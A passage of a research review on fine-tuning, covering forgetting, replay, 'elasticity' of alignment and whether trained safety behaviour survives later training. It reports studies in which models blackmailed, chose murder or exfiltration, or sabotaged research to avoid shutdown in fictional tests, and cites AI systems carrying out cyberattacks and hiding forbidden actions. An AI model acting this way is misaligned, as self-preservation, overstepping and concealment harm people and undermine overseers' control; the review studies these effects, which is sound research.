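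These numbers don't show whether replay is better than taking smaller steps, because Riemer and colleagues used a single learning rate, 10⁻⁴, chosen in early runs on the 3-billion-parameter model. Using the same rate for every model size may also explain why their larger models forgot more. The smallest model lost 9.3 points and the largest lost 20.9, which left it below the smallest model's starting score. Harmon and colleagues, by contrast, usually found that larger models forgot less.

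A KL penalty alone is hard to rely on, and a β that works in one setup may not work in another. Padmanabhan and colleagues added a KL penalty with a β of 0.1 to full fine-tuning, and it prevented forgetting in some cases but barely helped in others. With the same β, Riemer and colleagues saw almost no forgetting but much less learning.

Padmanabhan and colleagues had more success when they changed the training target. In their method, Distillation via Split Contexts (DiSC), a frozen copy of the model reads the earlier sentences of a document and makes predictions for a later sentence. The model being trained sees only the later sentence and learns to match those predictions, so it has to absorb the information in the earlier ones. They then looked for the best result that lowered scores in instruction following, mathematics or coding by no more than about 5 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered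 44.2% of questions about the news stories after DiSC and 36.3% after SFT. They tuned the learning rate for both methods, so smaller steps alone don't explain the difference.

Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models takes less compute, but Harmon and colleagues found that it didn't reliably help. One averaged model often repeated words or phrases without giving an answer. Dang and colleagues had improved their models by averaging weights, but combined two checkpoints from the same SFT run, which were probably much closer together.

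Another option is to keep both the original and fine-tuned models. Tang and colleagues had the fine-tuned model answer first, then gave its answer to the original model as context for the final response. On average, this preserved 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94.2% of the lost general ability. The developer has to run two models for every question, but doesn't need to retrain either.

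### Longer pretraining and fragile models

How much a model forgets may also depend on how long it was pretrained. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B. The base model kept improving as pretraining continued. But after the same instruction tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did about 3% worse on a test of instruction following, and 2% worse on science questions, than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.

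To study the cause, they pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more harm to models with longer pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Longer pretraining therefore improves a model but also makes it more sensitive to changes in its weights, and past some point the extra sensitivity outweighs the improvement. That point comes later when the changes are smaller.

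This is a separate argument for light fine-tuning, since base models have generally been trained on more and more text for their size. But the effect didn't appear in OLMo-7B with up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 2,500 when the effect began in OLMo-1B, so it doesn't show that larger models avoid the problem. Springer and colleagues also chose each learning rate by its score on the fine-tuning task, a rule that Joshi and colleagues blame for much of the forgetting in other studies. They note that limiting the size of the changes can reduce the damage, but may also limit what the model learns.

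Rofin and colleagues trace the sensitivity to the learning rate, which developers normally lower towards the end of pretraining. This lets the model settle in a sharper region, where a small change in the weights changes the loss more, so SFT does more damage at the same step size. But Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and sensitivity still grew with the length of pretraining. The decay can therefore be the main cause only if a longer schedule makes the model sharper, perhaps by giving it more time at low rates.

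### Separating step size, data and damage

The best evidence on learning rates comes from assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters and base models with about 1 billion. The missing experiment would start from a larger base model and vary the learning rate and the source of the responses independently. Every run would continue until it reached the same score on the new task, and researchers would repeat the runs with replay.

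If step size is the main cause of forgetting, SFT with small steps on another model's responses should preserve old abilities as well as on-policy training does. If the source of the responses matters more, a gap between the two methods should remain even at the lowest learning rate that reaches the target, as it did on the bar exam. Measuring KL divergence separately on prompts from the new task and from the old ones would show whether either measurement predicts forgetting across all the runs.

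Researchers would also have to test each old ability with answer options, with a free response, and with a free response after a few worked examples in the prompt. They could then briefly retrain a copy of each model on the abilities it seemed to have lost. A model that recovered an ability after ten examples had probably just stopped using it, but fine-tuning had probably erased the ability if the model needed nearly as many examples as one that had never learned it. Repeating the runs from earlier pretraining checkpoints would show whether longer pretraining makes erasure more common or only makes the learning rate harder to choose.

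## Does trained behaviour survive later training?

Later training can also make a model forget behaviour that earlier fine-tuning added. Developers usually train a model more than once. RL on mathematics and code may follow safety training, and customers may then fine-tune the finished assistant on their own data. The best-known experiment on whether behaviour survives this later training found close to the opposite of what critics of light fine-tuning would predict. They argue that light fine-tuning leaves behaviour easily lost, in which case more of the original fine-tuning should make it last longer.

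### A small dataset against a very large one

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, use "elasticity" to mean an aligned model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour. They divide it into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution, and rebound, the tendency of models to return faster the further training has moved them away.

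Their explanation treats a language model as a compression program. As in Vergara-Browne and colleagues, a dataset's compressed length is its training loss in bits, so training on several datasets means finding one code for all of them. The best shared code mostly suits the largest dataset, because shorter codes save the most bits there.

Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data and D₃ a still smaller dataset that comes later. Ji and colleagues derive

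$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

where γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂, and Θ means "proportional to, up to a constant". If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, a disturbance that changes the fit to pretraining text by 0.0001 nats per token changes the fit to the alignment data by roughly 0.1. They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the weaker spring stretches much further.

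The theorem assumes that the model learns all three datasets together, whereas real training happens in sequence. The theorem doesn't include order, learning rate or number of updates, so it can't be used to predict whether a behaviour lasts longer if the model learns it earlier. It also assumes that the datasets are unrelated, but alignment data is mostly ordinary language and so overlaps heavily with pretraining text. Finally, it assumes that the datasets' probabilities follow the same heavy-tailed pattern, a Pareto distribution. Ji and colleagues name this choice of distribution as the main limitation of their theory.

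The proof also has a problem with signs. The paper defines γ₁ and γ₂ as a constant minus the compression rate, so a higher value means shorter codes and a better fit. Both derivatives are positive, which would mean that the later data improves the fit to both datasets, but Ji and colleagues interpret the result as damage. The experiments are therefore better evidence for elasticity than the proof is.

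### Going back and going forward

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B for one epoch on each of three datasets, saving a checkpoint after every third of the data. Each checkpoint then answered new prompts. Training a checkpoint on a later one's answers moves it forward through fine-tuning, and training it on an earlier one's answers moves it back.

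Moving back gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes large (0.227 against 0.323 for Llama 3 8B on the Alpaca data) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721).

A pull towards pretraining is only one possible reason. The two directions use different texts, and the earlier checkpoint's answers may be easier to predict. The later checkpoint has also trained on everything the earlier one saw, so it should predict those answers fairly well from the start. The test did not return any model to its base, since even the earliest checkpoint had already been through a third of the fine-tuning.

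### More alignment data, faster decline

The rebound experiment is more directly relevant to how much to fine-tune. Ji and colleagues trained copies of Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, which was either continuing film reviews in a positive tone or answering questions safely. They then trained each copy on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite behaviour and used other models to score the results.

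The copies with more training on desirable behaviour started out better, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues interpret the steep fall as rebound and the levelling off as resistance, because by then the model is close to its pretrained distribution and tends to stay there.

This is evidence against the idea that more fine-tuning of the same kind makes behaviour last better through later training. It also fits poorly with the spring comparison, in which a larger alignment dataset acts as a stiffer spring and stretches less under the same force. On that view, the copies trained on 10,000 examples should have kept the trained behaviour longest.

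The score may fall quickly partly because SFT makes the largest updates for tokens to which the model assigns a low probability, and a model that has learned to write only positive reviews assigns a very low probability to negative words. This effect would not explain why the score ends up below the scores of copies with less training.

Ji and colleagues repeated the film-review test in reverse, training the models to be negative first and positive second, and saw the same pattern. This could mean that the model returns to a neutral middle from either side, or that whatever a model learned most recently is fragile. Measuring the distance from the base model would help to distinguish these explanations, but they scored only tone and safety.

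Rebound increased with model size across Qwen versions with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and it also appeared in a 72-billion-parameter model. In checkpoints of the small model TinyLlama, it increased with the length of pretraining. Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights, which may explain the TinyLlama result without a special pull towards the pretrained distribution.

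### Harmless data can do it too

Few developers deliberately train a model to do the opposite of what it learned before. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied more ordinary later training in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned two assistants on 3,000 harmless examples from Dolly, an instruction dataset, and chose the examples by the size of the gradient each produced.

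| Llama 3.1 8B trained on | KL divergence, pretrained model | KL divergence, aligned model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Random examples | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Middling gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

Before this training, attacks succeeded 3.2% of the time. Training on the examples with the largest gradients left the model closest to its pretrained version and furthest from its aligned one, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B. All the runs used the same number of examples and epochs, so the differences between them came from the content of the later data.

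These results fit elasticity, but the direct evidence for a pull back towards pretraining is modest. Bach and colleagues checked whether large gradients pointed from the aligned weights towards the pretrained ones. They found a weak to moderate relationship in parts of the final layer and none in the middle layers. The large-gradient examples were mostly questions paired with very short answers, which an assistant would normally answer at length. Some of the movement towards the pretrained model may therefore reflect a change of format.

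### Strong behaviour or preserved ability

Training a behaviour in more forcefully might make it last, but it can damage the model's other abilities. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) measured both effects. They began with answers by GPT-4.1 that showed either concern for animal welfare or a wish to avoid being shut down. They had either GPT-4.1 or the student model, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrite the answers to make the reasons more explicit, then trained the student on the rewritten answers.

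The teacher's rewrites produced the stronger trait in both cases, but they also lowered the student's score more on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. The original model scored about 73% to 74%, compared with 67% to 69% after training on its own rewrites and 57% to 60% after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5. Rewrites by a larger Qwen model lowered the score about as little as the student's own, so the larger drop was probably caused by unfamiliar writing rather than by a teacher that was too capable. On MMLU there was no clear difference between the animal-welfare models, and on a mathematics test scores fell by a similar amount whoever had done the rewriting.

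They then moved to a more realistic case from *Model Spec Midtraining*, a 2026 paper by Li, Wichers and colleagues. As de la Fuente and Conmy describe it, the full recipe is to train a model on synthetic documents, then fine-tune it on answers by Claude that follow a written specification. The specification here was a philosophy of impermanence, which should give a model less reason to protect itself. The student was Qwen3-32B, and the test was how often it chose murder or exfiltration (secretly copying data out) in fictional scenarios.

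De la Fuente and Conmy first studied the fine-tuning stage alone, using 9,963 answers by Claude Opus. They also tried replay, with 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to unrelated, generic prompts.

| Training | GPQA | Murder or exfiltration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | about 40–46% |
| Opus's answers | 48% | 2–3% |
| Qwen's own answers following the specification | 61% | 12% |
| Opus's answers, with replay mixed in from the start | 69% | 4% |
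| Opus's answers, with replay afterwards | 71% | 41% |

Mixing in replay from the start kept nearly all of both the new behaviour and the ability. Adding replay afterwards restored the ability but removed the new behaviour. The second result comes from a separate, earlier run, so the exact size of the difference is unreliable, but it is too large to dismiss.

GPQA scores fell partly because the model did not finish some of its answers. In a version that trained all the weights, it gave a final answer to only 71% of questions, down from about 98%, and replay raised this to 96%. But its accuracy had also fallen on the questions it did finish. That version lost about 20 points on GPQA even though it used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the same as the gentle tool-use run by Joshi and colleagues. A low learning rate evidently does not always prevent such losses when the data contains another model's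 reasoning.

The source of the replay answers also mattered. When Claude Sonnet answered the same generic prompts, the GPQA score stayed at 39%, compared with 72% in the matching test where Qwen answered them. The new behaviour survived in both cases. So the replay worked by training Qwen on its own way of reasoning, and adding harmless examples was not enough.

### Erasing a behaviour without attacking it

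De la Fuente and Conmy next gave two finished models released by Li, Wichers and colleagues the same further SFT on generic prompts with Qwen's own answers. One model had only been fine-tuned, and the other had trained on the synthetic documents before fine-tuning. GPQA scores recovered in both models, but murder and exfiltration became more common again.

A simple way to compare the two is the share of the trained change that survives:

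$$S(t) = \frac{m_{\text{start}} - m(t)}{m_{\text{start}} - m(0)}$$

Here m is the rate of bad behaviour, m_start is the rate before any alignment training, m(0) is the rate just after it and m(t) is the rate after t further updates. At its worst point, the model with only fine-tuning had lost 88% of the reduction from alignment training, so S was 0.12. The model trained on documents first had lost 39%, so S was 0.61. If alignment training had cut the rate from 40% to 10%, for example, these losses would raise it back to about 36% and 22%.

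A developer who checked only the GPQA score would have thought the further training was an improvement. This complicates the advice to train on a model's own outputs, which earlier experiments found does little damage to existing abilities. If the original Qwen wrote these answers, as it did for the replay data, they also reflected its old habits, and training on them would have made the model behave more like the original Qwen again, even though no example mentioned murder or self-interest.

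The result is weaker evidence for elasticity in the strict sense because Qwen3-32B was already an assistant, so it was returning to an earlier stage of post-training, not to a base model. De la Fuente and Conmy also tested each model only once, and they describe the result as strong evidence about the direction of the effect but not about its size. In their further comparisons, continuing to train the same LoRA adapter erased more of the behaviour than adding a new adapter or training all the weights, which suggests that the method of later training matters too.

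### Teaching reasons as well as actions

A model must learn a behaviour broadly enough to apply it in new situations before that behaviour can survive later training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on this problem at Anthropic after earlier Claude models had blackmailed people in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In their own tests, a model could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

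They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses to the same kind of scenario, with the assistant also discussing its values and explaining its choice. The best version of this data reduced the rate to about 3%, and enlarging it from around 30 million tokens to 85 million reduced the rate to about 1%.

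A much smaller dataset, of 3 million tokens, did equally well. It contained conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The assistant itself was never tempted to misbehave, so the training looked quite unlike the test. The model trained on this data also did better on a broader set of alignment tests than the one trained on 85 million tokens of close imitations of the test.

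The quality of the explanations seems to account for most of the effect. The rate was about 1% when Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), and 19% when they skipped that step.

De la Fuente and Conmy tested a tiny version of the same idea. They trained Qwen3-4B to put its final answers to mathematics problems in a box, then checked whether it also boxed answers to other questions. It did so 10% of the time after training on examples alone, and 95% of the time when each example began with a statement that the model always boxed its answers. But an irrelevant opening sentence, that the question came from a larger set of problems, also raised the rate to 63%, which they couldn't explain. Some of the benefit of adding reasons may therefore have little to do with their content.

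Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI characters who behaved admirably. Training on a large, well-built set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They think that a model in an unfamiliar situation acts the way pretraining taught it to expect an AI to act, and that the documents change this expectation. This explanation fits the persona selection model. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

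To see whether the improvement lasted, they put four versions of a smaller Claude model through the same RL. The versions that had trained on the documents behaved better both before and after it. This is encouraging, but the RL also rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the behaviour would survive a long run of RL on programming, or the kind of generic SFT that erased Qwen's.

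Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but they have not solved the problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems carried out cyberattacks on real systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. The update sets out research priorities and is not an experiment, but it comes from inside the company that reported the most encouraging results.

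### Starting before fine-tuning

If a model falls back on its pretrained distribution, a developer could change that distribution. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well under pressure. For another, they removed most text about AI, and for a third they added documents about AI systems that behave badly.

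Each model chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. The ordinary base model chose the bad action 45% of the time. Filtering lowered this to 31%, and adding the good examples lowered it to 9%. The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions from sources the documents weren't based on, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

Every model then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO. Given a system prompt to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the added good examples. This advantage survived far more SFT than LIMA or the models in the rebound experiment received.

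Three limitations call for caution. The safety data in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the tests concerned deception and power-seeking. The later training therefore did little to oppose or reinforce the behaviour under test. The synthetic documents also contained more tokens than the SFT data, which had about 4 billion, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the alignment data's timing from the effect of its amount. Finally, the models in the tests chose between two written options, which is easier than behaving well over a long task.

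Pretraining doesn't permanently fix a model's behaviour either. Tice and colleagues found that the model trained with added documents about bad AI behaved worst before post-training, but better than the ordinary model afterwards. They suggest that a bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has had more exposure to it. They also found that adding documents about good AI in only the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit. The data therefore doesn't have to come very early, which helps developers who already have a base model.

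*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing survival directly. The researchers pretrained small models on data with short judgements inserted throughout, each saying whether the preceding text was safe. They then trained the models to make the same kind of judgement in their answers. Other models learned this habit only in post-training. Both kinds remained safe after harmless fine-tuning. When fine-tuned on harmful data, the models that had learned the habit only in post-training soon lost it, while the others kept it for much longer.

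This is the clearest sign that a behaviour lasts longer when pretraining and post-training both teach it. But the protection against harmful fine-tuning depended partly on the developer controlling the later fine-tuning and how the model ran afterwards, and most of it disappeared when Li and colleagues removed those controls. Teaching a behaviour early can help a company that hosts its own model, but it doesn't make openly released weights safe from someone determined to change them.

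### Amount, content or timing?

The evidence that more SFT makes behaviour last longer is weak. In the rebound experiment, training on ten times as many examples made the behaviour less durable under opposing training. Kutasov and colleagues got better behaviour from more data, but improving the responses helped far more than adding more of them. They also measured behaviour in new situations, not resistance to later training.

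There is good evidence that the content of the training data explains how widely a behaviour applies. The 3 million tokens of advice would count as light fine-tuning by current post-training standards, yet they had as much effect as 85 million tokens of narrower examples. It is less clear that training on reasons also makes a behaviour harder to erase, because the only later training in that work rewarded the same behaviour.

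Timing seems to matter most for whether trained behaviour survives later training. De la Fuente and Conmy found that replay preserved the new behaviour when they mixed it in from the start, but erased it when they applied it last. Behaviour also lasted longer when documents or pretraining had introduced it before alignment fine-tuning began. However, the models that started earlier usually received more alignment training in total, and in a different form. Nobody in these studies gave two models the same alignment data at different times and then tried to remove the behaviour from both with further training.

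This suggests that people who want to fine-tune lightly could train some of the behaviour during the last part of base-model training and keep the later SFT short. But this would alter the pretrained distribution that light fine-tuning is supposed to preserve, so it would suit someone who wants durable behaviour with little SFT better than someone who wants to stay close to ordinary web text.

The basic comparison between light and heavy fine-tuning is still missing. Researchers could train copies of one base model on the same alignment examples for one, three, ten and thirty epochs, then put every copy through the same later training and track S(t) throughout. Measuring a share of the original change matters because a model whose behaviour changed more can lose more points. A copy that drops by 30 points may have kept a larger fraction of what it learned than one that drops by 15.

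Researchers would need to repeat this experiment with several kinds of later training, including harmless SFT, RL on mathematics and a small amount of opposing data, since a behaviour might survive one and not another. A second series could keep the number of updates fixed and vary the number of different examples, because the rebound experiment didn't separate their effects. A third could move the same examples into the end of base-model training. If S(t) fell more slowly in the copies trained for more epochs, light fine-tuning would make the behaviour less durable. If it fell at the same rate or faster, developers could stop early without making the behaviour easier to erase.
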